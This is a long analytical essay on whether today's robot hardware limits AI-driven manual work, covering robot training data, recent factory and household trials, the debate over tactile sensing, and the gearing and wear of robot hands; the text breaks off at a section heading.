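Training then favours whatever movements raise the score, whether or not a person ever made them. *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, on the robotics blog It Can Think, lists several research systems that reached success rates of up to 100% on particular tasks this way. It also notes that robots with touch sensors have an advantage here, because they can learn how to use touch by trial. Pilots' demonstrations don't show this, since pilots can rarely feel what the robot feels.

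Trials on real robots are slow, and failures break things. Developers can run thousands of attempts at once in simulation, but a simulator may get friction or the folding of cloth wrong, and a policy can learn movements that work only in simulation. Video of people working is plentiful and shows hands moving at full speed, but it doesn't record the forces or the commands a robot would need. Adding human video to the training still roughly doubled Physical Intelligence's results in situations that appeared only in that video, according to eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test*.

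### The shortage of robot data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that robots face a data gap of 100,000 years, which is about how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. According to It Can Think, Physical Intelligence spent a year collecting some 10,000 hours of robot data for its original model, π0, equivalent to 14 months of continuous work. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful at a few jobs, then letting them collect data while doing paid work.

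Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in his essay *Sporks of AGI* that substitutes for real robot data can't fill the gap. He compares simulations, human videos and hand-held grippers to sporks, which work as both spoon and fork but neither very well. What a model learns from a substitute carries over to a real robot only where the model treats the two as the same situation. As models improve, they get better at detecting the difference, so less carries over. Developers can hide the difference, for instance by removing the human hands from a video, but this also removes information the model could have used. Levine therefore wants real robot data at the centre of training, with substitutes as a supplement.

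Generalist AI's results count against the stronger version of this view. The company trained the base of GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of recordings from devices that people wore while working, with no robot data. The model then needed only about one hour of robot data for each task. The results are still partly consistent with Levine's argument, because the model would not have learned to use the robot's body without that hour.

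Half a million hours is 57 years of continuous recording, which is tiny by Goldberg's measure. That comparison is loose because an hour of video contains far more data than an hour of reading, though much of it is repetitive. Comparing GEN-1 with a person is more revealing. Someone aged 20 has been awake for roughly 117,000 hours, less than a quarter of the hours in GEN-1's training data, yet can do far more kinds of physical work. Existing training methods must therefore be using data inefficiently, unless evolution has given people a head start that no amount of data could easily replace.

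One reply to the data-shortage argument is that a human-level AI that learned movement as efficiently as a person would not need 100,000 years of data. If it learned less efficiently, it could still do the work of the engineers who build simulators, collect demonstrations and train fast policies.

Inference Magazine doubts that the engineering route would be quick, because it would still need slow, expensive trials on real robots. The magazine also expects simulated worlds to help more with planning and large movements than with fine motor control. It cites DeepMind's Genie 2, which could keep a simulated world consistent for only about a minute.

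AI models now do some of this engineering themselves. When Google DeepMind developed Gemini Robotics 2.5, a general model, Gemini 4 Argon, built realistic simulations of real scenes and generated thousands of varied practice runs in them, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Argon also watched videos of failed attempts, suggested causes, and tested remedies in simulation and on real robots. Since October, Physical Intelligence has let customers upload their own data, train its models further on it and run them over the internet. An AI that could do an engineer's desk job could presumably use such a service without inventing anything. People still supplied real demonstrations and robots in both cases, so the real-world testing that Inference Magazine describes is still needed, but it seems to take weeks rather than years for a new task.

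### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and the Mercedes-Benz trial

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model in November. The company tested it on more than 200 tasks and reports that success rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier model, depending on the type of task, while the work went 20% to 30% faster. Those percentages must be averages, because the model went from no successes to many on several tasks, as 智东西's figures show:

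| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a mug off a hook and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

The company still supports the same kinds of robot, including the Apollo 2 humanoid with five-fingered hands and a pair of Franka arms with grippers. It probably compared the two models on the same machines, in which case the hand was not the reason the earlier model failed to close a toolbox. The 40% result for trousers could be due to either the hardware or the model.

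In the Mercedes-Benz trial, Apollo 2 worked at car plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It picked metal brackets from bins of loose parts in the order the production line needed them and placed them in the right containers. A planning model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time. According to Jeff Cardenas, who runs the robot's maker, Apptronik, a few weeks of extra training greatly improved the model, and its performance dropped little when it moved to the real production line.

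How good 96% is depends on what counts as one attempt. If an attempt is one bracket, the robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). It would make about 40 mistakes per 1,000 brackets, and a person or another machine would have to catch them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that the company did not disclose the number of attempts, how long the trial lasted or how fast the line ran. The trial therefore shows that an existing humanoid's body can sort brackets in a real factory, but not whether it could keep up with the line. Sorting brackets is also a simple job for a five-fingered hand.

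The previous version of the model did better with plain grippers than with such hands. DeepMind's own July figures, reported in Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, show that the Apollo humanoid succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 44% of attempts to tie a rubbish bag. The same hand turned the bulb both ways, so it was strong and mobile enough, and it probably failed at lining up the thread.

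With grippers, by contrast, the Franka arms scored 89.6% on precise insertion, a figure that *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) takes from DeepMind's charts. GPT-6 Astra, using other arms, failed all 11 attempts to get a plug into a socket. The parts were different, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that ordinary arms with two-jaw grippers can make at least some tight fits, and that a large part of what the general model lacked was practice at the task.

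### Household chores with simple grippers

In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of chores that were supposed to be nearly impossible for existing robots. Soon afterwards, Physical Intelligence tried them by training its π0.6 model further on each chore, with less than nine hours of data for most. The robots put a key in a lock and turned it, made a peanut butter sandwich, washed a greasy pan, turned a sock inside out and went through a self-closing door. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an average success rate of 52%. A standard vision-language model trained on the same chore data, but with no earlier robot training, never succeeded.

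Holson had picked some of the chores because he thought they needed particular hardware. He expected spreading peanut butter to require force feedback, and turning a sock inside out or turning a key to require a hand with many fingers. He later admitted to being "wrong on all those counts", since the company had used only cameras and pincer grippers. An expert had mistaken a lack of skill for a lack of hardware, on tasks where that mistake is easy to make. But the robots' success rate was only 52%, which is far from reliable, and better sensors or fingers might still be the easiest way to raise it.

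The robot's body made two chores impossible. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, so it could not turn a dress shirt the right way out. It also couldn't peel an orange until the company gave it a metal tool, which was against the rules. Training could not have solved either problem, but neither required an invention, only a narrower gripper and a tool that already exists. If most hardware limits are like these, existing designs could do nearly all such work, though someone would have to keep fitting the right attachment to each robot.

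The company's next model, π0.7, has had something close to a direct test of control parity. According to ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills*, it folded T-shirts with an industrial arm for which it had no laundry data, and its own developers rated the results as comparable to those of operators with hundreds of hours of remote-control experience. This was a single task, and nobody has published the same comparison across a wide range of jobs.

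π0.7 also needs a good planner. At first it succeeded in only 5% of attempts to use an air fryer, but the rate rose to 95% after its developers spent half an hour rewording the instructions, as BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain* reports. Levine said that it can't make toast when told simply to make toast, though it can if someone talks it through the steps. A human-level AI could supply those steps, and it could try hundreds of wordings without getting bored. In this respect the general models and the robot-trained ones have complementary weaknesses.

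### Paid shifts and faster movements

Physical Intelligence's partners have used its models in work for customers. Physical Intelligence reports that one robot packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people stepped in for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports a packing rate of 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds, and 92% autonomy for a laundry robot. The robots worked at commercially meaningful speeds and ran much longer than in a typical demonstration.

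GEN-1 is the best evidence that an AI can move a robot faster than its human teachers do. It folded a cardboard box in 12.1 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models, and packed a phone into a case in 15.5. Generalist AI attributes the speed partly to learning from experience and partly to its recordings of people using their hands, which lack the hesitation of remote control. Robot arms can therefore work faster than they do under human pilots, at least when folding boxes. A practised packer can probably fold such a box in five to ten seconds, so the robot is perhaps half as fast as a person. In the rough calculation for a $20,000 robot, an AI working at half pace did $20 worth of labour for $8.

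The model was also reliable. On the tasks Generalist AI chose to compare, it succeeded 99% of the time on average, up from 64% for the company's previous model and 19% for a model without the earlier training. GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help, and in similar streaks it folded more than 200 boxes and packed over 1,800 blocks. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That is 1.5% for the boxes and 3.5% for the T-shirts. These limits assume that the company didn't publish only its best streaks.

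These runs used an ordinary commercial arm supplied by Elite Robots (2026), so they needed no new kind of robot. But all the objects were light, and a run of a few hours reveals little about wear. Generalist AI says that some tasks it attempted did not reach 99% and that others would need to be faster or more reliable to be useful, but it doesn't name them. A list of those tasks would help more in finding the hardware's limits than another long run with boxes.

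Researchers at Physical Intelligence said in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robots are limited more by intelligence than by hardware. Their company sells that intelligence, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the past year's results mostly support it for light work. Success rates have risen from zero to well over half on robots whose bodies changed little or not at all. Where the body did set the limit, the problem was its shape, which companies could fix with existing parts.

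### Whether human level includes learning to move

People need only hours to learn to steer an unfamiliar robot, but they already have decades of experience using their own bodies. The robot model GEN-1 likewise needs one hour on a robot after half a million hours of watching people work, and similar models mostly fail without such preparation. An AI that matched people only at desk work might have none of this preparation.

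How much the premise about AI pilots assumes depends on what "human-level" includes. Byrnes's definition of AGI includes steering unfamiliar robots, so the premise is true by definition and the dispute is about when such an AI will exist. If the term covers only thinking tasks, a human-level AI could write an excellent manual on tying shoelaces but fail to tie them with a robot.

The premise can still be true under the narrower definition, because training a robot policy is largely a thinking task. Suppose that 10,000 tasks make up most manual work, which is only a guess, and that each needs one hour of robot data. The total would be 10,000 hours, as much as Physical Intelligence collected for π0. A fleet of 1,000 robots could gather that in ten hours. One hour is too little for hard chores, since Physical Intelligence reached only a 52% success rate with up to nine hours of data. At 100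 hours per task, the same 1,000 robots would need about six weeks of continuous work. Breakages, resetting the objects after every attempt and finding 10,000 realistic workplaces would make it take much longer.

Under the narrower definition, the premise is a forecast of how long an AI would take to train its own fast policies. That forecast could be off by years even if the robots stayed the same. It would fail completely only for skills that an AI could not learn, with any amount of practice, from the signals that existing robots record.

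## Whether fine manipulation needs a sense of touch

Most robots have little or no sense of touch, and practice can't teach a robot to use a signal it never receives. Rodney Brooks argues in a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, that today's humanoids will fail at skilled handwork for this reason. Brooks has designed robots for decades, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. His current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment, so he has a stake in the outcome.

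### Brooks's argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
2. Companies train today's humanoids mainly on video of people working.
3. Video contains no touch data.
4. Machine learning succeeds only when engineers first put the right signals into a suitable form, and nobody knows how to do that for touch.
5. Today's humanoids will therefore not learn dexterity.

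To support the second premise, Brooks cites two leading American companies. Figure had announced it would teach its robots new skills from first-person video of everyday life. Tesla was moving away from motion-capture suits and remote control, and its workers recorded chores with five cameras mounted on a helmet and backpack.

With the fourth premise, Brooks answers the objection that robot hands might improve as much as speech recognition, image labelling and chatbots did once engineers stopped writing rules and let large networks learn from data. He says those networks never learned from raw data. Engineers cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split each slice into frequency bands before a speech program learns from it. They build image networks to recognise a cat equally well in any part of a picture, and they break text into short chunks for language models. These methods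 grew out of long experience of recording sound, pictures and text for people elsewhere, but nobody has comparable experience of recording touch and playing it back.

Brooks claims that the training data leaves out touch, and that dexterity requires better touch sensing than any laboratory has built. If only the data is missing, a human-level AI could collect it with existing robots and sensors. But if Brooks is also right about the sensors, existing hardware would not be enough, and someone would have to invent better sensors.

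### What the hand feels

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. They come in four main kinds:

| Receptor | What it detects | What that reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Merkel | Steady pressure and edges | Shape and texture |
| Meissner | Small, quick changes in the skin, about 5 to 50 a second | An object starting to slip |
| Pacinian | Vibration, about 40 to 400 cycles a second | A held tool touching something |
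| Ruffini | Stretching of the skin | The direction of a pull |

People mostly use these signals to check a plan. Before lifting a carton of milk, they guess its weight and slipperiness from sight and memory and plan their grip accordingly, usually 10% to 40% tighter than the minimum needed to hold it. The receptors then signal each event in the plan, such as the fingers meeting the carton and the carton leaving the table. If a signal differs from what the brain expected, they start to adjust their grip about a tenth of a second later. Brooks thinks robots need to learn this too. Most policies turn each set of sensor readings directly into a movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

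### People with numb fingers

Brooks relies heavily on two films from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a physiologist at Umeå University in Sweden who has studied touch for decades. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised, though she can still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles.

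She fails several times to pick a match out of the box, then fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. She straightens the matches in the box, gets hold of one, fumbles it into position and lights it. The attempt takes about four times as long as the first.

The film shows that a person can do the job without feeling in the fingertips, though touch makes it much faster. A robot that was four times slower could still be profitable, on the rough figures for a $20,000 machine. The film features only one person, who had no time to get used to numb fingers.

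A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025) numbed the thumb, index finger and middle finger of 11 people and had them move metal pegs 6 millimetres wide into holes 6.5 millimetres wide and back again. Everyone finished, but they took longer and pushed with different forces. Six of the participants also received salt-water injections, which did not have this effect.

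The volunteers compensated by watching their hands. With normal feeling, their eyes moved to the next target about 159 milliseconds ahead of the hand as they placed the pegs. When their fingers were numb, the lead shrank to 73 milliseconds in the first of the two experiments. They were using sight in place of touch, which left less time for planning. The people in that experiment placed 160 pegs with the numbed hand without getting consistently faster, so brief practice didn't remove the handicap.

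Numbness impairs simple gripping less than fine manipulation. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, people with numbed fingers lifted a 665-gram device without dropping it. Earlier experiments with lighter objects found that numbed people squeeze harder than usual, which prevents slips if the object is sturdy. Squeezing harder doesn't help with an egg, or with a thin spring that buckles under pressure.

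Long practice can make up for a much greater loss of sensation. Bournemouth University describes a man named Ian who lost all sense of touch and body position below the neck at 19. After months of rehabilitation, he could move his limbs again by watching them and consciously controlling each movement. A robot without touch sensors has one advantage over Ian, because its encoders always measure its joint angles.

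These experiments support Brooks's first premise if dexterity means working quickly and smoothly, but not the stronger claim that fine work is impossible without touch in the fingertips. They are also an imperfect guide to robots, because a numb finger is still soft and grips well, while many robot fingers are hard and slippery.

### How robot touch sensors work

Chris Paxton, the roboticist who writes It Can Think, disagrees with Brooks. His main objection is that everyone in the industry already knows touch matters. Figure has put touch sensors in the hands of its newest humanoid, and the Chinese company Sharpa has shown a remote-controlled robot with touch sensors dealing blackjack. 1X's NEO had no touch sensors when Paxton wrote in late 2025, but the hand 1X presented in July 2026 has them. Brooks was right that some companies' training plans ignore touch, but companies are adding touch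 sensors to their robots.

Engineers have several ways to measure touch:

- **A camera behind a gel** films the inside of a soft fingertip from below. When an object presses into the gel, software works out its shape and the forces from the way the surface deforms.
- **A pressure array** is a thin grid of material whose electrical resistance changes under pressure. It maps where the object is pressing and how hard, but usually can't detect a sideways pull.
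- **A magnetic skin** has small magnets in a soft pad. Pressing or dragging the pad moves the magnets, and sensors underneath measure the change in the magnetic field, which reveals sideways forces as well.
- **A contact microphone** under the fingertip picks up the vibrations of knocks and slips. It can't measure a steady grip.

Zorin, Si and colleagues (2026) compared six commercial and home-made sensors in *TacO*. To measure how fast each sensor settled, they pressed it repeatedly and timed how long it took to reach 90% of its highest reading.

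| Sensor | Detail | Readings per second | Time to settle | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pressure pad | One reading | As needed | 17 ms | $5 |
| Pressure array | One reading every 2 mm | 20–100 | 174 ms | $35 |
| Magnetic skin | Five readings | 100 | 29 ms | $35 |
| Camera behind a gel | One reading every 0.1 mm | 60–120 | 132 ms | $965 |
| Contact microphone | One reading | 44,100 | 37 ms | $27 |

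The sixth sensor, which had liquid metal in silicone channels, took over a second.

The best of these sensors already measure finer detail than skin does. The receptors for fine detail in a human fingertip are roughly 0.7 millimetres apart. A single camera sensor produces an image of 76,800 points (320 by 240), more than four times the number of receptors in an entire hand.

Skin combines detail with speed better than a camera or a microphone does. A sensor has to take at least two readings per cycle to record a vibration, so a camera taking 120 pictures a second can't capture any above 60 cycles a second. Human skin responds to vibrations of up to about 400 cycles a second. A contact microphone easily covers that range, but it can't locate the contact. A robot's fingertip could contain both, but a designer would have to fit them in alongside the motors or tendons.

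Another weakness is that touch sensors often don't cover the whole hand. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one of the most capable touch-guided policies so far on a pair of Sharpa hands with 22 degrees of freedom each. They still list hardware as a bottleneck because the sensors distort, their calibration differs between devices, and the palms lack dense sensing. People often use their palms, for instance to steady a jar while the fingers turn the lid.

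Useful touch sensors don't have to be expensive. Camera sensors for ten fingertips would cost $9,650 at the price Zorin and colleagues report, almost half as much as a NEO. Ten pressure arrays would cost $350, and in their trials the cheap sensors were about as useful as the camera sensor.

Less is known about durability. Zorin and colleagues pressed each sensor 60 times, usually over an hour, and the pressure array's resting reading and the magnetic skin's readings drifted even in that time. New pads can also give different readings from the ones they replace, so a policy may control its grip less accurately after a repair. Human skin wears too, but it heals, and the brain adjusts to the change.

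### The same robot with and without touch

The best way to measure what touch adds is to train a policy twice on the same demonstrations, once with touch readings and once without. Yang, Tangri and colleagues did this in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026), using a single arm whose gripper had two cheap pressure arrays. On three of the tasks, they also tested the policies with and without a camera on the robot's wrist. Two other cameras filmed the scene throughout.

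| Task | Neither touch nor wrist camera | Wrist camera only | Touch only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a rigid block | – | 60% | – | 60% |
| Placing a sponge without squashing it | – | 76% | – | 88% |
| Placing a block in a tight space | – | 50% | – | 63% |
| Putting a straw through a lid | – | 43% | – | 65% |
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 50% | 82% | 72% |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 33% | 47% | 50% |
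| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 47% | 72% | 65% |

Touch helped most where the cameras could not see the contact. The robot took the marker out of the bag in 13 of 60 attempts without touch or a wrist camera, and in 49 of 60 with touch. Touch made no difference with the rigid block, and the gains with the sponge and the tight space were small enough to be due to chance.

But these policies were not very good. Each learned from about 200 demonstrations, and the robot dropped or misplaced the rigid block in two attempts out of five. GEN-1, which was trained on half a million hours of recordings, succeeded 99% of the time on selected tasks. A better-trained policy might need touch less because it could get more information from the pictures, or it might make better use of the touch readings.

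Niu and colleagues' policy had much more training, including 22,889 hours of first-person video, and touch still helped it. Across six tasks, with partial credit for unfinished attempts, it averaged 65% with touch and 42% without. Touch raised its score from 34% to 70% for pulling out a card and from 23% to 47% for opening a lock. Screwing in a light bulb remained difficult, at 35% with touch and 20% without.

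The policy uses touch somewhat as Brooks recommends. A slow part of the network uses the camera images to plan a batch of 16 movements, and a fast part corrects the plan four times during the batch using the latest touch readings. When both parts ran at the same rate, the score fell to 60%.

Adding a sensor can also make a robot perform worse. When Niu and colleagues gave touch readings to π0.5, a Physical Intelligence policy trained without them, its average score on 12 tasks fell from 17% to 6%. In Zorin and colleagues' trials, the success rate for moving a can fell from 95% to 80% with the camera sensor, partly because the robot began hitting the table. So a human-level AI would gain little from adding touch sensors to a robot unless it also retrained the policy to use them.

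Some of the benefit of touch sensors comes from the soft, grippy pads that many of them have. When Zorin and colleagues ignored all touch readings, robots with grippy pads moved a can successfully in 81% of attempts, compared with 63% for robots with slippery pads. A plain rubber pad might therefore provide part of the benefit at almost no cost. However, grippy pads made it harder to turn a container on the table, because the container has to slide. Touch readings largely solved that problem by letting the robot control how hard it pressed.

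### Senses that can stand in for touch

Driverless cars suggest another reply to Brooks. Waymo's taxis lack many of a human driver's senses, but they have lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. Robots might likewise become dexterous with different senses from ours.

The lidar analogy is helpful but incomplete. Lidar directly measures distances that drivers have to estimate. To replace touch, a sensor would have to detect whether an object is slipping, how hard the fingers are pressing and what they are pressing on. Cameras and motors can detect these things only in some situations.

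**Wrist cameras** are the substitute for touch that Paxton emphasises. They can see into cupboards that the head cameras can't, and they show objects bending under the grip. In Yang, Tangri and colleagues' trials, adding a wrist camera raised the success rate of policies without touch by about 18 to 28 percentage points. In the wiping task, a wrist camera replaced most of what touch provided once the robot was holding the eraser. From that point, the robot finished the job in 28 of 31 attempts with only a wrist camera, 43 of 48 with only touch, and 13 of 23 with neither. But it picked up the eraser much more reliably with touch.

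A gripper's motor draws more current when the jaws meet resistance, so a robot can detect that it is holding something without any sensor in its fingers. Paxton makes a similar point about NEO, whose tendons can be used to measure force. Motor current works best for detecting firm grips, because the motor also draws current to overcome friction in the gears, which can hide the light pressure of a thin or delicate object.

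A robot can move deliberately to find out things its camera or motors would not otherwise detect. In Leet and colleagues' test, the stronger models lifted the gripper to see whether it held a bowl. A robot can also poke a sponge and watch it dent, or tilt a carton to see whether milk moves inside. These checks take time, much as the volunteers with numb fingers took longer because they had to look.

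Surgeons who operate through robots without force feedback also judge force by sight, but they have a magnified view, which a robot clearing plates from a table will usually lack. A robot could have several cameras on each hand, though, and an AI could watch all of them at once.

### Whether the missing data can be collected

Brooks wrote that people had no technology for recording and replaying touch. Han, Peng and colleagues have since collected about 5,000 hours of touch data in 24 categories of task for *Learning Heterogeneous Tactile Representation for General Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). Two thirds of the data came from people wearing gloves with sensors, and the rest from remote-controlled robot hands.

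Recordings from different sensors are hard to combine because a camera image, a pressure map and a magnetic reading have different formats. Han and colleagues converted each sensor's readings to positions on a standard fingertip. They then hid parts of each recording and trained a network to predict a summary of the contact in the hidden parts rather than the exact readings. Brooks says learning needs this kind of preparation.

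The network seems to work. Adding it to four existing policies raised average success on 26 real tasks by 14 to 26 percentage points. Feeding in the raw readings instead improved success by at most about half as much. In simulation, robots succeeded in 69% of attempts with the network, 46% with a simpler network trained for each task, and 21% without touch.

Other collections are smaller. *Spark-0* (2026) describes 1,000 hours recorded by 32 people wearing gloves with 460 sensing points per hand. The researchers had to ignore 140 of those points because bending the glove produced false pressure readings. *TouchScale* (2026) adds 500 hours and notes that first-person video collections, some with over 20,000 hours, generally contain no touch measurements. *TouchAnything* (2026) instead estimates touch from ordinary video, using 20 hours of recordings that pair video with pressure maps of both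 hands. If such estimates become accurate, Brooks's third premise will be only partly true, though no program can recover a pressure that had no visible effect.

Even 5,000 hours is just 1% of the recordings used to train GEN-1. Gloves should make the total grow quickly, since one person can record several hours a day without a robot. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how much such recordings can help in *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation*. They had 150 remote-control demonstrations for each of five tasks, and 1,000 more from people wearing touch gloves.

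On three of the tasks, the robot scored 0% with only the remote-control demonstrations. Adding 500 glove recordings per task raised the score to 29%, and adding all 1,000 raised it to 84%. With only the glove recordings, the robot also scored 0%, because a human movement isn't a usable command for a robot hand. Across all five tasks, the full system scored 70%, and a version without touch scored 26%. These scores include partial credit and come from only ten trials per task.

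The robot scored 80% at screwing in a light bulb. Niu and colleagues' policy, using the same model of hand, scored 35% on their own version of the task. The tests and scoring differed, but much of the difficulty evidently lay in the training.

The clearest separation of data from sensors comes from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*. They first trained a "teacher" policy with cameras and touch. Then they trained a "student" that had only the cameras to choose the same movements as the teacher. With *v*ₜ for the camera images at moment *t*, *u*ₜ for the touch readings and *a*ₜ for the demonstrated movement, the student's training roughly minimised:

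Σ ‖π_student(*v*ₜ) − π_teacher(*v*ₜ, *u*ₜ)‖² + Σ ‖π_student(*v*ₜ) − *a*ₜ‖²

The first sum makes the student imitate a policy that can feel, and the second makes it imitate the demonstration. (The full method also matches signals inside the two networks.)

On four real tasks, an ordinary policy without touch succeeded in 50% of attempts, the teacher in 76.25% and the student in 72.5%. The student therefore got about six sevenths of the benefit of touch, even though the robot it ran on had no touch sensors. It had learned to choose suitable movements from visual input.

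But the policies with and without touch each inserted a USB plug in only 25% of attempts. The student also depended on a good view. In simulation, the teacher inserted a tube in 100% of attempts and the student in 92%. With the cameras at awkward angles, the teacher succeeded in 99% of attempts, while the student fell to 58%.

A robot trained on touch data can thus do without touch sensors when it can see what it is doing. This weakens Brooks's argument, because companies can record touch with gloves and use the recordings to train robots that have no touch sensors. But the same experiments support his view that video alone leaves out valuable information.

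### Which tasks need touch

A robot strictly needs touch only under certain conditions. Suppose that two situations produce the same camera images and motor readings but require different actions, and that no single action works in both. A policy without touch can't tell them apart. If the first situation occurs with probability *p*, then:

highest possible success rate = max(*p*, 1 − *p*)

If two equally common situations look the same but need different actions, even a perfect policy would succeed only half the time. A more intelligent AI could do better only by finding another action that makes the difference visible.

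Such cases are less common than they seem. In Zorin and colleagues' test, some cans were empty and others contained marbles, but they all looked the same. The policies with touch learned a different grip for each kind, while those without touch used an in-between grip for both. That grip was often good enough, and robots using it moved the heavy cans in 40% to 90% of attempts, depending on the type of fingertip.

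The trials suggest a rough division:

| Role of touch | Tasks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dispensable | Folding towels and T-shirts, placing rigid objects, spreading peanut butter, turning a key | Robots have done these with cameras and simple grippers |
| Helpful | Inserting plugs and straws, wiping, turning a single page, screwing in a bulb, reaching into a bag | Success often rises by 15 to 60 points, but robots sometimes succeed without touch |
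| Apparently necessary | Telling look-alike materials apart, choosing a rough stone by feel, working where no camera fits | The deciding information is hidden from the robot's other sensors |

Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, explains that laundry is in the first group because a robot can see whether it is holding a towel, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in only about half of their attempts at chores such as spreading peanut butter and turning a key, so touch might still help with tasks that can be done without it.

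The last group has the least evidence. In Li and colleagues' trials, the robot had to sort balls that looked alike but were made of different materials. Without touch it scored 20%, the score for gripping every ball securely and sorting none. With touch it scored 56%. A robot without touch might still be able to tell the balls apart by squeezing each one and watching how much it gives. Mechanics often loosen a bolt behind an engine by feel, but none of these trials included anything like that. A thin camera on a flexible stalk might let a robot see some of that work.

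Even a few tasks in the last group matter to the claim that existing robots could do all manual work, because no controller would let a robot without touch do them. But the claim covers any machine an engineer could build today, and touch sensors are already on sale for $5 to $965. Brooks may be right that none of them matches a human fingertip, but the tasks researchers have tested so far didn't require one that does. For example, a $5 pad that gives a single reading helped a robot turn a container as reliably as a magnetic skin did. Finer work, such as sewing or threading a needle, might well require a better sensor, and a pad that works for an afternoon in a laboratory may not survive months of gripping.

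## The strength, precision and wear of robot hands

A robot hand needs motors to supply its force, and a human-sized hand has little room for them. Inference Magazine gave weak hands as one reason it thought today's robots would be unable to do some human tasks even with perfect software. A hand also has to keep working for months, and companies now putting robots into factories and warehouses complain about wear at least as much as about weakness.

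### Why fingers need gears

An electric motor's torque comes from magnetic forces on the surface of its rotor, the part that spins. If a designer halves every dimension of a motor, the rotor has a quarter of the surface and the forces act at half the radius, so the torque falls to about an eighth. Small motors also waste more electricity as heat for the same torque. This matters most when a hand holds something still, because the motors then do no mechanical work and all the electricity they use becomes heat.

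Designers fit small, fast motors with high-ratio gears to increase their force. *Aero Hand Open* (Wang, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-fingered hand whose motors are geared down 205 to 1. Each fingertip can press with about 12 newtons, the weight of 1.2 kilograms. Without the gears, the same motor would press with the weight of about six grams.

The drawback is that gears make the rotor harder to move from the joint's side. Inertia, written *J*, is resistance to a change in speed. When a joint speeds up at a rate α, a rotor behind gears with ratio *N* has to speed up at *N*α, which takes a torque of *J*_rotor × *N*α at the motor. The gears multiply this by *N* again at the joint, so the rotor's inertia there is:

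*J*_joint = *N*² × *J*_rotor

A gear ratio of 6, which suits the legs of some running robots, multiplies the rotor's inertia by 36. A ratio of 288, found in some small servos, multiplies it by 82,944.

The second figure is less alarming than it looks, because finger rotors are tiny. The rotor that Wang and colleagues measured has an inertia of 0.371 gram-centimetres squared. The rotor of the wrist motor in *DexWrist* (2025) has 200 times as much inertia, but the motor's gear ratio is only 13. After gearing, the two inertias are similar, at about 15,600 gram-centimetres squared for the finger motor and about 12,500 for the wrist motor.

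A finger, though, is much lighter than the hand and load that a wrist has to carry. A finger 8 centimetres long that weighs 25 grams has an inertia of about 530 gram-centimetres squared. A motor like Wang and colleagues', connected straight to its base joint, would make the finger some 30 times harder to start or stop. The fingertip would hit an egg as if it weighed about 250 grams, compared with 8 grams without the motor.

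The energy of a collision depends on the square of the speed, so the geared finger can touch the egg just as softly if it closes five to six times more slowly. It needs to slow down only for the last centimetre, which adds about a tenth of a second if the finger was moving at half a metre a second. A good controller can therefore handle expected contact. Unexpected contact is harder to handle because the finger hits at full speed and doesn't give way.

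A joint is backdrivable if a push from outside can move it. Friction in the gears makes this harder, and it also limits how well motor current can replace a touch sensor. A touch of 0.1 newtons at the tip of the 8-centimetre finger produces a torque at the motor of about 1% of the motor's maximum, and gear friction can easily be larger than that.

Better software recovers some of this information. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026), a survey of more than 40 hands, lists one that estimates forces from its drive system to within 0.2 newtons, about the weight of 20 grams. That is precise enough to hold a mug, but perhaps not to pick a raspberry. Soft finger pads also help, because they spread out the impact before the gears have to move.

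### Other ways to drive a finger

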